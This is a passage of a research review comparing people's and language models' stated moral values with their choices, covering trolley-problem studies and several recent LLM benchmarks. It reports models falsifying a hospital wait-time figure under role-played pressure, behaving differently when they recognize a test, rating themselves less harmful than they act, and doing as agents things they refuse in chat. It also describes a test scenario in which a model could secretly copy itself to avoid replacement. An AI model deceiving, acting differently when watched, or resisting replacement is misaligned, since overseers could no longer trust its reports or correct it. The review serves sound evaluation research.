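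Participants gave a similar mixture of reasons for their first choice. Some cited less total pain or a refusal to hurt anyone. Others thought the pair would suffer less because they had each other, or didn't want to be responsible and preferred to let fate decide. These people let the pair be shocked, which the standard scoring would treat as a deontological refusal. But thinking that pain is easier in company gives a person no reason to refuse to bomb a hideout.

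### Answers from four years earlier

Dickinson tested prediction over a much longer period than two weeks. He recruited 301 people who had answered six hypothetical trolley problems in an online study four to five years earlier, and gave them a new task he calls the Payoff-Trolley game. The tracks hold bags of money instead of people. Each bag is another participant's $1 bonus, which is lost if the trolley runs over it. Participants decided in 15 scenarios, with zero to five bags on each track, whether to pull a lever that diverts the trolley. The decision-maker's own bonus was not at risk. Dickinson then drew some groups and one scenario at random and paid bonuses according to the decisions made.

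Dickinson preregistered the prediction that people would make the same kind of choice in both studies. The table shows how much the chance of each kind of choice rose if the person had made it in the hypothetical version, holding constant age, sex, sleepiness, concern for others and scores on a reasoning test. The p values are one-tailed, so they count only results in the predicted direction and are half the size of two-tailed ones.

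| Choice in the money version | Increase if the person had chosen likewise in the hypothetical version | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed the smaller number of bonuses in all 12 unequal scenarios | 13 points | .003 |
| Did so in the six unequal scenarios with bags on both tracks | 7 points | .058 |
| Let the trolley run at least once when pulling the lever would have destroyed fewer bonuses | 18 points | .035 |
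| Pulled the lever at least once when this saved nothing on balance | 13 points | .072 |
| Pulled the lever at least once when this destroyed more bonuses | 5 points | not significant |

A one-tailed test is legitimate when the researcher has committed to a direction in advance, as Dickinson had. But there are five tests, and if we divide the usual 5% threshold among them, only the result in the first row is significant. The 13-point rise in that row corresponds to a correlation of at most about .2, which is modest but still notable after more than four years.

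It is less clear what these choices have to do with morality. Dickinson calls it an "immoral omission" to let the trolley run when that destroys more bonuses than diverting it would. With five bags on one track and one on the other, this is the deontological choice, which about a quarter of people make in the train story. With $1 bonuses, hardly anyone made it. Going by the shares that Dickinson gives for two halves of his sample, only 14 of the 301 participants made an "immoral omission" in any scenario, so the result in the third row is based on those 14 people.

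About 40 of the 301 participants failed to minimize the damage in the six scenarios with bags on both tracks. At most 14 of them could have done so by leaving the lever alone. The other 26 or more must have pulled it at least once when this destroyed *more* of other people's money, which no moral theory recommends. They may have been spiteful or inattentive. If they were inattentive, the trolley task would be predicting carelessness, and people who click through one online study carelessly may well do the same in another.

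The results of the reasoning test fit this explanation. The test has six questions, each with a tempting wrong answer, and measures cognitive reflection, the habit of checking one's first thought. Each additional correct answer lowered the chance of pulling the lever for no net benefit by about 6 points and raised the chance of minimizing the damage throughout by 3. This can't be the full explanation, because the hypothetical choices still helped predict the real ones when the reasoning score was held constant. Dickinson also acknowledges a puzzling difference from the earlier study, in which better reasoners were *less* likely to come out as utilitarian.

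The personality scales did not predict people's choices about money. Participants had earlier completed measures of "dark" traits (sadism, Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy) and "light" ones (faith in humanity, valuing people for themselves, and treating them as ends), which had predicted choices in the hypothetical study. Dickinson had expected people with dark traits to do more harm in the money choices and people with light traits to do less. If anything, people with darker scores were a little less likely to let the trolley run over the larger pile (2.6% against 6.8%), but these figures represent only four people and ten, too few to support a conclusion. The sample was otherwise well suited to finding an effect, as about 80% of participants came from the top and bottom quarters of the light-to-dark range. The mouse experiment also found no link between such traits and the real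 choice, though it had too few participants for this to be strong evidence.

Dickinson acknowledges that $1 is a small stake and suggests repeating the game with other stakes. The pictures on the screen labeled each bag $5 while the instructions said $1, but he thinks this mismatch is unlikely to have influenced anyone.

### Within and across kinds of moral task

The results of the three studies form a fairly regular pattern. The table lists them without plus or minus signs, from the most similar pairs of tasks to the least similar.

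| What researchers used to predict | What they predicted | Size of the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Giving money to a charity | Not taking money from a charity | .65 |
| Hypothetical train dilemma | Tuberculosis dilemma, a week apart | .50 |
| Giving money to a charity | Trust, reciprocity, paying into a shared fund, rewarding others | .20 to .40 |
| Oxford scale, instrumental harm | Tuberculosis dilemma | .29 |
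| Hypothetical dilemmas about deaths | Shocking one person to spare two | "moderate" or "very modest" |
| Hypothetical trolley problems | Destroying other people's bonuses, over four years later | at most about .2 |
| Tuberculosis dilemma | Lying for charity | .16 |
| Tuberculosis dilemma | Bribe, statement, group donation, traffic lights | .03 to .06 |
| Tuberculosis dilemma | All the games with one's own money at stake | .00 to .05 |

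The compatibility principle roughly predicts this order, but it doesn't explain why games about one's own money correlate so much more strongly with each other than games about means and ends do. Paying into a shared fund and rewarding another player seem no more alike than lying for charity and bribing for charity. The reason may be that all the money games measure how much of their own money people are willing to give up, so one tendency can affect every game, whereas each ends-against-means game involves a different act that a person might refuse to do. Bénabou and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people have only a vague idea of what they prefer when means and ends conflict, so minor cues can sway them. The correlation of .50 between the two trolley problems is evidence against applying this explanation to trolley problems, but it might still be right about bribes and pointless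 red lights.

Not all the evidence shows that prediction drops sharply from one kind of task to another. Dickinson cites an experiment he ran with Masclet in 2019, in which answers to trolley problems predicted antisocial choices with real payoffs in a quite different game. That study, like his later one, counted choices that do harm for no benefit, and someone who would send a trolley into the larger group for no reason may well be nasty in other games too. Ordinary trolley problems don't identify such people, because there is a reasonable case for either answer.

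Bénabou and colleagues advise anyone using these instruments to measure the behavior they care about in its own setting. They give the example of self-driving cars, where knowing how people choose in a trolley problem, or whether they would lie for charity, doesn't tell an engineer how they would want a car to resolve a similar conflict. Measures of generosity can be extrapolated further, because the dictator game predicts behavior in other sharing games, and Bénabou and colleagues cite several studies in which it also predicted helpful behavior outside the laboratory.

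None of the three studies asked people in advance what they would do in the exact situation they later faced. The advance questions were about deaths, while the real choices were about medical treatment, electric shocks or dollars. Bénabou and colleagues did pose the tuberculosis dilemma hypothetically, but not to the people who faced the real one. Comparing the same people's predictions and choices in the same situation should favor hypothetical questions most. It would probably produce a correlation above .50, and would also show how much of the remaining gap comes from the stakes.

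## Moral questionnaires given to language models, 2022 to 2026

Several teams have compared language models' stated values or moral judgments with their choices, and most found a weak or moderate link. In most of these studies, however, the model makes its choice by picking an option from a list, and nothing happens as a result. In research on people, this would count as comparing a questionnaire with a hypothetical dilemma, not with conduct.

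### Early tests

The earliest studies are now mainly of historical interest. Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to GPT-3 and other models and compared the scores with those of people of different political views. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models came closer to human answers. Abdulhai and colleagues also found prompts that pushed a model towards particular foundations, and these prompts could change its behaviour in other tasks, including a dialogue about giving to charity.

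The result resembles those of experiments that changed people's intentions and then measured their behavior. One prompt can shift both a model's answers and its choices, but this doesn't show whether the answers a model gives without such a prompt predict what it normally does.

In 2024 Nunes and colleagues tested whether models are moral hypocrites by giving GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 the same questionnaire and short descriptions of people violating one of the foundations. Each model was fairly consistent within the questionnaire and within the descriptions, but its abstract ratings conflicted with its judgments of the concrete violations. "Hypocrisy" is a strong word for this, because the models only made judgments and never had to act on them.

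*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a systematic review, reports that models generally score as consequentialist, averse to harm and concerned with fairness. It warns that these results don't necessarily reflect stable moral beliefs. In one study it cites, models adjusted their moral justifications to the political identity mentioned in the prompt. On the Defining Issues Test, which uses Kohlberg's stages, models' high scores drop substantially when researchers change the language or wording. Developers have since replaced the models in these studies, but the findings are still a reason not to treat a single questionnaire score as a property of a model.

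### Stated values and chosen actions in 12 countries

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory that people everywhere share a set of basic values, such as security, benevolence and power, but rank them differently. The study paired each of 12 countries with each of 11 topics to create settings such as work in India or religion in the United States. In each setting, seven models stated whether they agreed with each of 56 specific values. In a separate task, they chose, for each value, between an action that expressed it and one that went against it. Averaging over eight wordings of each task gave 7,392 pairs of answers per model.

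A model's answer about a value conflicted with its chosen action in only 14 to 19% of the pairs. But the models agreed with most of the values and mostly chose the actions that expressed them, so answers and actions would often have matched by chance. Shen and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which here measures the overlap between the cases where a model said it disagreed with a value and the cases where it chose the action opposing that value. The score runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap).

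F1 scores aren't comparable with the correlations in the research on people. But we can use the F1 score and the published counts of mismatches to estimate how many pairs fall into each combination of answer and action, and then calculate a correlation. Shen and colleagues don't report the figures in the last column.

| Model | Pairs that didn't match | Average F1 across countries | Implied r across pairs |
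|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 15% | .56 | .48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 16% | .51 | .42 |
| GPT-4o | 14% | .49 | .41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15% | .44 | .38 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% | .46 | .37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15% | .41 | .37 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 19% | .18 | .24 |

GPT-4o-mini chose the action that opposed a value in about half of the cases where it had answered that it disagreed with the value, and in 7% of the cases where it had answered that it agreed, so its answers were informative but far from reliable. GPT-3.5-turbo chose the opposing action in fewer than 3% of all pairs, so its low score mostly reflects a tendency to pick the action that expressed the value, whatever its earlier answer.

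Some of the mismatches may come from how the options were written. For example, a model rejected "social power" at work in India and then chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines. Shen and colleagues treat this as a sign of risk, but these are also ordinary management tasks. Another model endorsed loyalty and then chose to criticize members of its religious group when it disagreed with them, but many loyal people do the same. A language model wrote the actions, and 27 annotators who reviewed a sample of 90 rated 88% as correct. Since the other 12% were in doubt, a mismatch rate of 14 to 19% may overstate the models' inconsistency.

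Three of the models, including GPT-4o-mini, tended to be less consistent when the setting was in Africa or Asia than in North America or Europe. GPT-4o-mini's consistency score was .67 for the United States and .47 for the Philippines. If this pattern holds for newer models, a single score could hide large differences between the places where people use them.

### Ten models and 47 people

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave people and models the same two instruments. The first was the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which respondents rate from 1 to 6 how much they resemble the people in 40 short descriptions. It gives a score for each of Schwartz's ten basic values.

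For the second, the researchers collected 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice about work, money, education, relationships or ethics. In one, a mother learns that her son's father is taking the boy to his new partner's house without consulting her, although the parents had agreed to discuss such things. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each wrote ten actions for every post, one for each value, and the researchers arranged these into 15,000 questions with four options. The mother could, for example, insist on being consulted in future or suggest a meeting to clarify the agreement. The values a respondent chose most often were their "enacted" values, and the ones they rated highest on the questionnaire were their "declared" values.

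The ten models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen-2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, Seed-1.6 and GLM-4.5. Newer versions have since replaced nearly all of them. The human participants were 47 Americans who passed attention checks, out of 55 recruited.

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 10 | 47 |
| Dilemma questions per respondent | 15,000 (Grok 4 answered a tenth of them) | about 107 |
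| Correlation between two respondents' questionnaire profiles | above .85 for most pairs, but .70 on average for pairs that included Gemini | between -.79 and .98 |
| Correlation between two respondents' dilemma profiles | .99 to 1.00 | between -.79 and .98 |
| Correlation between declared and enacted values | .32 | .41 |

The models' profiles on the dilemmas were almost identical, whether the developer was American or Chinese. A profile shows only how often a respondent chose each of the ten values, so two models whose profiles have a correlation of 1.00 could still have answered many individual questions differently, giving different advice to the same person.

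People differed from one another much more than models did, though some of this is sampling error. If a person's true rate of choosing a value is 10%, the observed rate in 107 answers will usually fall within about 6 percentage points of it. With a model's 15,000 answers, the margin is about half a point. Two people with the same values would therefore look less alike than two models with the same values. People also gave the same answer only 69% of the time when a dilemma came up twice in one session. Neither sampling error nor this inconsistency could easily explain correlations as low as -.79, so the people almost certainly did differ more than the models.

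The most quoted result is the weak correlation between declared and enacted values, .32 for models and .41 for people. Huang and colleagues call this a "knowledge-action gap" and emphasize that both groups show it. The correlations compare each group's average declared and enacted profiles across the ten values, so they show whether the values a group rates highest are also the ones it chooses most often. They don't show whether someone who rates security higher than other people do also chooses the secure option more often, which rank-order prediction would require.

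Both correlations are also based on only ten values. If those values are treated as a random sample, the 95% interval is roughly -.39 to .79 for the models and -.30 to .83 for the people, so the difference between .32 and .41 is no evidence that people are more consistent than models.

The correlations between questionnaire and dilemma answers in people and in models aren't independent findings either. The average questionnaire profiles of people and models correlated at .91, and their average dilemma profiles at .99. If two groups answer each instrument in nearly the same way, the link between the instruments will probably be similar in both groups. The link might be weak because of the instruments rather than any shared inconsistency. For example, an action that GPT-4o wrote to express power may be bad advice for a worried mother, so even someone who values power might avoid it.

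In a further experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek correctly identified the option that best fitted a given value about 89% of the time. They did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who strongly held the value. The drop was largest for Gemini, at 3.9% on average and 6.6% for achievement. Huang and colleagues call this "role-play resistance", but a person who strongly values achievement doesn't always choose the most ambitious option, so a small drop could also reflect realistic role-play.

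Across five wordings of the prompt, questionnaire scores varied by 9.3% of their average and dilemma choices by 2.5%. Translating the questionnaire into Chinese made little difference, with correlations of at least .95 between each model's English and Chinese profiles. In contrast, *One Model, Many Morals* found that profiles on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire differed between languages.

### Judging and acting in the same situation

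A model can hold a value without thinking that value should decide a particular case, so a tighter test is to describe one situation and compare what the model judges right with what it chooses to do. For *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) wrote 248 such scenarios with the help of Claude and GPT models. In each, somebody is under pressure to do something wrong, for example to save a job or help a friend.

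In one scenario, Dana works in the administration office of a hospital whose average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes. The state pays a bonus if the average is below 30, and the bonus funds three jobs, including Dana's. The model first reads about Dana in the third person and says which option she should choose. In a separate conversation, it reads "You are Dana" and replies with the letter of an option. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), consistently judged that Dana should enter the true figure, 38 minutes. When told it was Dana, it entered 29 in 20 of 32 attempts.

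Simply counting such contradictions would exaggerate the effect of the pressure, because a model's answers also vary when nothing is at stake. Reblitz-Richardson therefore wrote a second version of each scenario, with the incentive replaced by mundane details, and calculated

pressure effect = (A − J) with the incentive − (A − J) without it

where A is the probability that the model chooses the wrong option when acting, and J is the probability that it favors that option when judging. The table shows the averages for OLMo-3 on 136 scenarios.

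| | Acting (A) | Judging (J) | Gap (A − J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the incentive | .44 | .26 | .18 |
| Without the incentive | .28 | .16 | .12 |

The pressure effect was .054 before rounding, with a 95% interval from .021 to .086. About two thirds of the gap existed without any incentive. One likely reason is that the model reasoned before judging but had to act immediately.

Over repeated attempts, OLMo-3 took the action it had judged wrong more than half the time in 19% of these scenarios, compared with 10% of the versions without an incentive. The interval for that difference extends down to zero. The 19% doesn't estimate how often the model acts against its judgment in general, because Reblitz-Richardson chose the 136 scenarios partly because they had tempted it. In another 74 scenarios, the model's verdict was too unstable to use as a standard.

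Reblitz-Richardson then compared five models on 586 scenarios chosen without regard to any model's behavior. The models gave single-letter answers both when judging and when acting. To check that the test could detect a large gap between judgment and action, Reblitz-Richardson included a condition in which the operator's instructions were to choose the wrong action.

| Model | Effect of pressure, in percentage points (95% interval) | Effect of a direct order, in percentage points |
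|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct (Ai2) | 1.8 (0.8 to 2.9) | 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Meta) | 2.8 (2.0 to 3.6) | 62 |
| Tulu 3 (Ai2) | 0.1 (-0.7 to 1.0) | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (Alibaba) | -0.8 (-2.3 to 0.9) | 52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning (OpenAI) | -0.1 (-1.1 to 0.8) | 50 |

Meta's Llama model and Tulu 3 are especially useful to compare because Meta and Ai2 built them from the same Llama 3.1 model. They differ in post-training, which teaches a model that can already predict text to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Only Meta's version showed a pressure effect. The difference was 2.7 points, with an interval from 1.7 to 3.7.

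This is good evidence that post-training affects whether a model's choices follow its own judgments. The cause is unclear because the two versions differ in training data, method and prompt format. The effect is also small. The pressure raised the probability of the wrong choice by less than three percentage points, compared with 50 or more for a direct order. All five models are small, and the newest systems may behave differently.

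Asking a model to reason first made a much larger difference. OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 either reasoned about the stakes before choosing or, as a control, restated the situation at the same length. Reasoning lowered Llama's probability of the wrong choice by 35 points and OLMo-3's by about 8, though OLMo-3 rarely finished its reasoning in the space allowed. Reasoning also helped when there was no incentive. For models that reason before acting, judgments may therefore predict actions better than the main results suggest.

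Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested the effect of reasoning in a different way. Models stated which of Schwartz's values they would encourage in a user and then wrote replies, either at once or after four steps of reasoning. Reblitz-Richardson reports that reasoning alone didn't bring the replies into line with the stated values, and notes that the study had no control for the length of the reasoning. Both results could be true, because deciding whether to falsify a number is a narrower task than expressing ten values in a conversation.

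Reasoning doesn't always make a model kinder. Reblitz-Richardson wrote 264 scenarios in which obeying an approval rule would let somebody come to harm. Without reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B broke the rule to protect the person in 140 of the 258 scenarios with usable answers. After reasoning, it did so in 65. The model's judgment, tested separately after reasoning, usually matched the choice it made after reasoning. A model can therefore act consistently with its own judgment and still do something many people would think wrong.

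### Questions about the task itself

Research on people suggests asking about the behavior one wants to predict. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* tested this with 11 models and four tasks: taking risks in a card game, giving in to a majority, reporting confidence honestly, and associating groups with stereotypes. Before each task, a model answered questions about it, such as whether it intended to turn over cards carefully. For comparison, the model also answered a general questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits, which include agreeableness and conscientiousness.

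Each correlation compares about 54 runs of the same model, which differ in settings such as the randomness of its answers. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlations were:

| Task | r with questions about the task |
|---|---|
| Reporting confidence honestly | .67 |
| Giving in to a majority | .47 |
| Taking risks | .22 |
| Stereotyped associations | -.59 |

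The table gives the result for one set of questions per task. Pooled over all the sets of questions, the correlation for the first three tasks was .40, similar to the correlation between intentions and behavior in people. The Big Five scores did not predict behavior in any of these three tasks, and their best correlations were only .06 to .07. On the stereotype task, models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias showed more bias. The researchers had expected this reversal because research on people often finds that explicit and unconscious attitudes differ.

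Individual models differed widely from these averages. The correlation across tasks was .75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and -.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers tended to predict the opposite of what it did.

Models' answers and behavior may also have agreed within one conversation simply because both followed the questionnaire's wording. The questionnaire came in versions that described opposite policies, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains, and models tended to adopt the policy they had just read about. When the researchers put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the correlation disappeared for giving in to a majority but remained for stereotyped associations and, to some extent, honesty. Separate conversations are closer to practical use, since a company will usually test a model in one conversation and customers will use it in others.

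Contreras studied more natural behavior, using 2,500 replies to open-ended prompts. People's ratings of the replies had almost no relation to how the 25 models described themselves, but ratings by language models sometimes matched the self-descriptions more closely. On responsiveness, self-descriptions correlated at .53 with the language models' ratings and at .18 with people's. Researchers who use one model to grade another can therefore find a link between self-description and behavior that would not appear in people's ratings of the same replies.

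### What counted as behavior

The size of these links can't be compared directly, because the researchers calculated them across different things.

| Study | Link | Calculated across | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | r of about .24 to .48 (implied) | 7,392 pairs of answers within each model | Picking one of two described actions |
| Huang and colleagues | r = .32 | 10 values, averaged over ten models | Picking one of four described actions |
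| Reblitz-Richardson | Pressure adds 0 to 3 points to the gap between acting and judging | 586 scenarios within each model | Picking a described action by letter |
| *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* | r = .40, pooled over three tasks | About 54 runs of each model | Choices and answers in laboratory tasks |
| Contreras | r = .09 | 25 models | Replies that people rated |

Only Contreras compared models to test whether those that describe themselves as having more of a quality also show more of it, and his questionnaire wasn't about morality. The other studies tested whether one model's answers agree with its own choices in other cases or under other settings. None of them tested the leading models of October 2026.

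The three studies most directly about values and morality all used hypothetical choices. When OLMo-3 picked the letter for 29 minutes, for example, it didn't falsify any hospital records. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) is more explicit about this. It asks a model three questions about the same situation, "Is it right to report?", "Do people report?" and "Do you report?", and classifies the answer to the third as an intention.

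*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and adapt to them. Answering a multiple-choice question once doesn't meet that definition. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) objects to using questionnaires for agents at all.

Two studies that Reblitz-Richardson cites come closer to an agentic task, in which a model acts through tools over several steps. Shao and colleagues (2024) found that models answer questions about privacy better than they respect privacy when acting as agents. George Strakhov (2025), who lists Anthropic's Claude as his co-author, gave nine models the same dilemmas twice, once as theoretical questions and once with the models acting as agents that could call software tools. As agents, the models changed their choice in 47.6% of 351 pairs, more often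 towards intervening less.

The 47.6% figure includes ordinary inconsistency, because Strakhov took only one answer in each mode and didn't measure how often a model changes its answer to the same question. OLMo-3 changed its verdict in 30% of scenarios when Reblitz-Richardson paraphrased them. If the models in Strakhov's study were equally inconsistent, much of the 47.6% would not come from the difference between theory and action.

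## How much prediction to expect from a language model's answers

Studies of language models have measured such different things that their results can't be combined into one figure for how well a model's moral answers predict its conduct. The research on people is much larger and provides a starting point. The table sorts the correlations from that research by how closely the question or task resembled the act.

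| What researchers compared | Typical r | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A general scale and a single act | about .1 to .3 | General attitudes and a specific behavior (.13); moral identity and observed conduct (.17) |
| A question matched to an act, and that act | about .5 | Attitudes toward the specific behavior (.54); intentions (.53) |
| A general scale and many acts added up | about .6 to .7 | Religious attitudes and 100 reported religious behaviors |
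| One moral task and a near copy of it | .50 | The train dilemma and the tuberculosis dilemma |
| One moral task and a different one | about 0 to .2 | Six choices between a good outcome and a moral rule (.04 on average) |

The first row applies when someone uses a moral questionnaire to predict a particular act. Companies usually want to know something broader, such as whether a model tends to behave decently. The correlations in the third row are a poor guide to this because they come from religion, where one attitude is related to churchgoing, prayer and donations alike. Moral choices are much less strongly correlated with one another, as the last row shows. The best human figure for broad moral conduct is probably the .25 correlation between moral identity and reports from people who knew the participant.

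If models were like people, a general moral score would correlate with conduct at about .1 to .25, and an answer to a question about the act itself at about .5. Whether to expect higher or lower correlations for models depends on why the human ones are low.

### Which causes of the human gap apply to models

The most important cause of weak prediction in people also applies to language models, because it comes from how general the questions are. A model's general rating of fairness is as vague about particular acts as a person's.

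Temptation mostly doesn't apply to language models. FeldmanHall's participants wanted to keep their money, which a model has no use for. An agent does have a task, though, and people can give it orders. In Reblitz-Richardson's scenarios, an incentive to do wrong had little effect on the models' choices, while a direct order had a very large one. The main influence competing with a model's stated values is therefore likely to be an instruction. Instructions differ between deployments, so answers a model gives without them leave out much of what will determine its behavior.

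Models are also free of many of the accidents that make a single human act hard to predict, such as running late for a train. But they can still go off track in long tasks. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Edward James Young cite evidence that models are less reliable over long conversations than in single replies, possibly because one mistake makes further mistakes more likely.

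Models show something like the human wish to look good. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked nine models to predict their own behavior on nine tests. On the six tests where a high rate means harmful behavior, the models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for "capable AI agents in general". The cause may differ from the one in people, because training a model to be harmless could teach it to describe itself as harmless whether or not it behaves that way.

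Models can also fail to act on what they have correctly worked out, which is unusual in people. Van Duijn and colleagues describe models that correctly predict an opponent's next move, or work out that two players should take turns, and then don't adapt their own play. If moral conduct works similarly, a model could answer a question about a situation correctly and then not act on that answer when it faces the situation.

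### Reasons to expect less

Language models learn from text that probably includes the questionnaires and a great deal of writing about them. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four questionnaires, including the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. When asked to name the trait that each item measures, the models scored .94 out of 1 on average. Some could also answer an item so as to get a particular score when told to. GPT-5 missed the target score by 0.10 points on average, whereas random answers would miss by about two points.

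The evidence that models had memorized the items is weaker. Given only a questionnaire's name and an item's number, the average model produced text no closer to the real item than a short definition of the trait. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire also showed less contamination than the most popular personality and values questionnaires. Models may be able to name the trait an item measures just by reading the item, since one about emotional suffering clearly concerns care.

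A model that knows how to get a certain score isn't necessarily aiming for it, and people can fake questionnaires too. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) also treats how obvious it is what the items measure as a weakness of using human questionnaires on models. The more serious problem is that when people honestly rate fairness, they draw on their life so far, which also shapes what they do. A model can produce a consistent moral profile from texts about how decent people answer, and nothing guarantees that this profile depends on whatever shapes the model's actions.

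Models' answers also depend on how a question is asked. Contreras tested 25 models for the same tendencies, using statements to rate and short scenarios with four options. The two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders (r = -.07), so they can't both predict the same behavior well.

Unstable answers don't explain the whole gap between judging and acting. Reblitz-Richardson worded each scenario in four ways, and OLMo-3 named the same option every time in only 67 of the 136 scenarios in the main analysis. The effect of pressure was slightly larger in those 67 than in the full set (.079 against .054).

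A model may also recognize that it is being tested. Hartshorne and May disguised their honesty tests as schoolwork, but nobody can disguise a moral questionnaire. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which models could tell transcripts of tests from other transcripts, and studies in which models behaved differently when they recognized a test.

A model that recognizes a test can change how it acts as well as how it answers a questionnaire. Some of the largest models in Blandfort and Pawar's study almost never misbehaved on the agentic tests, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the models normally behave that way or were responding to being tested. If a model behaves unusually well both when it answers and when researchers watch it act, its answers will match its actions, but the match will be weak evidence of what it does for customers.

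### The case against questionnaires for agents

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young make the fullest argument that answers to written questions can't reveal how safe an agent is. They object to the common practice of giving a model short descriptions of situations, often with a few options to choose from, and treating its replies as evidence of a broad tendency such as safety or ethical behavior. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that supplies the model with information, carries out its commands and stores its notes. Anyone who judges an agent by written answers assumes that the answers show how the model will behave inside a scaffold, and that behavior in the situations described carries over to other situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concentrate on the first assumption, which they think researchers have neglected.

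They describe four differences between answering and acting:

- **Inputs.** A question states the relevant facts in a paragraph. An agent has to find them among messages, files and records, most of which have nothing to do with the decision.
- **Outputs.** A question offers two or three options. An agent builds its own actions out of many small commands, each of which may look harmless.
- **Interaction.** A question ends with one reply, while an agent sees the results of each step and adjusts.
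- **Processing.** A scaffold prompts the model to plan and gives it a memory, so the model goes through different steps before it acts.

Their example illustrates the first two differences. In the written question, a model reads that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself to avoid this, then says whether it will. In the agent's version, the model receives a stream of office data that includes colleagues' lunch plans, a fire safety policy, a cheerful email announcing an update to a new model, and a folder containing deployment instructions. Nobody mentions copying. The written question therefore tests how the model would respond to an idea that might never come up in the office data, or that might come up in a form nobody thought to ask about.

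They cite a scaffold that raised a model's success rate on an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. This shows that scaffolds change what models can do, but a model can get better at puzzles without becoming more or less honest. Their most relevant evidence comes from studies that compared the same model in conversation and as an agent. In one, models that usually refuse harmful requests in conversation often carried them out as agents. In another, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

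In *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026), researchers presented the same scenario to models either as a safety verdict (allow or block) or as a choice between commands, then altered the models' internal activity. Alterations that strongly changed the verdicts had much smaller and less reliable effects on the choice of command. The two formats matched, so a difference between question and scaffold can't explain this result.

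Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also consider two reasons to expect answers to predict an agent's behavior. First, the model might process a description of a situation just as it would process the situation itself. They think this is unlikely, given the differences above and models' ability to recognize tests. Second, the model might predict what it would do, which works only if it knows how it would behave and reports this accurately.

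They doubt both that a model knows how it will behave and that it would say so truthfully. A model's first and largest stage of training can't include examples of its own behavior, because the model doesn't exist yet, and later training gives it little reason to learn to predict itself. A model that did know might still give a false answer, for example because training has taught it to tell people what they want to hear. The paper acknowledges that models trained to write insecure computer code could describe this habit without having been trained to describe it, which suggests limited self-knowledge. It calls its overall argument preliminary and the question an open empirical one.

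### Does the argument cover matched questions?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young support their case with evidence about people, including the experiments of FeldmanHall and colleagues and the 2018 mouse experiment, which they describe as showing that hypothetical answers are "simply not predictive" of real decisions. They also cite research on professional ethicists, who return library books less often than their peers and are no more considerate at conferences. They conclude only that, since people's answers and actions differ in important ways, nobody should assume without strong evidence that the answers and actions of AI systems don't.

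The human evidence supports that conclusion, but less strongly than they suggest:

- The mouse experiment had too few participants to show that dilemmas don't predict behavior, and later experiments by Bostyn's team found that they do to some extent.
- The studies of ethicists mostly compare one profession with another. They show that knowing a lot about ethics doesn't make people behave better, but a person's answers could still predict that person's conduct.
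- FeldmanHall and colleagues found a large gap for a short description and almost none for a detailed hypothetical version of the task. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young mention that the gap grew as the description became barer, but this is also a reason to think that better questions would help.

They don't discuss Ajzen and Fishbein's compatibility principle or the correlations of about .5 for matched questions. The omission doesn't undermine their conclusion about broad tendencies, because a question matched to one act isn't meant to measure one. They also accept that written questions may be valid for narrow risks in chat. The harder case is a question about one particular thing an agent might do.

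Their four differences suggest that such a question can't match the act very closely. A researcher can ask a student about adding points to next week's test because both know what the test will be like. An agent's situation changes as it works, partly because of its own earlier steps. The researcher would have to write out the whole episode in advance, and at that point it would be easier to run the episode than to ask about it.

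Blandfort and Pawar tested roughly this by asking models to predict their own behavior in nine tests. One test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees, separately for each school subject. The researchers calculated the correlation between each model's predicted and measured rates across the subjects. They did the same for the situations in the other tests, which covered bias, lying under pressure and misconduct by agents. The table shows the averages.

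| What the prediction was based on | Average r |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | .04 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | .24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | .28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact test questions | .35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | .53 |

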